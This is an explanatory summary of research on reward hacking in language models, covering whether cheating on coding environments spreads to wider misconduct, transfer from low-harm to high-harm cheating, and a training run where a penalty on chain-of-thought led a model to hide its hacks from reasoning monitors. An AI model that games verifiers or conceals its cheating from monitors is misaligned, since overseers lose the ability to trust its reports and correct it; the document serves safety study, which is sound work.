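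Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that learning to cheat led to almost no wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments without telling them about any cheats. Both models discovered cheats and used them in some new environments, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. A commenter on their post said that several unpublished attempts to produce the effect with RL had failed.

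One possible explanation is that misconduct spreads only when somebody has first taught the model about reward hacking, which may lead it to associate reward hacking with a malicious character. Another is that some models are less susceptible. The results for GPT-OSS 120b support the second explanation, since it also changed very little in Golechha and colleagues' experiment, where the instructions did describe the cheats. However, Yudelson and Ivanov made both of their models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on insecure code. Real models' pretraining data probably includes discussion of reward hacking, so developers can't count on a model starting out unaware of it.

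A model that learns to cheat in minor ways may also become more likely to cheat in serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after a model learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which would make the cheating easier to carry over.

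The evidence justifies treating a faulty verifier as a possible safety problem, especially since repairing it improves training anyway. A developer could track signs of cheating during a training run and, when they increase, stop to check which environments the model had just practised in. But environments are only one influence on behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but cautions that this may not hold for other models.

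### A penalty on written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can often catch them planning to cheat. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the frequency of hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

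If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a fall of about 10% and concluded that training was making the model more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

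Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning) warns that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well-behaved current models are. If a developer uses these models' reasoning to start training the next ones, the next ones may also learn to leave things out. Anthropic didn't rely much on written reasoning in its own risk assessment, so the damage to that assessment was limited. A developer that does rely on it should check before every training run that no verifier can see the reasoning, including any that came with a purchased environment.
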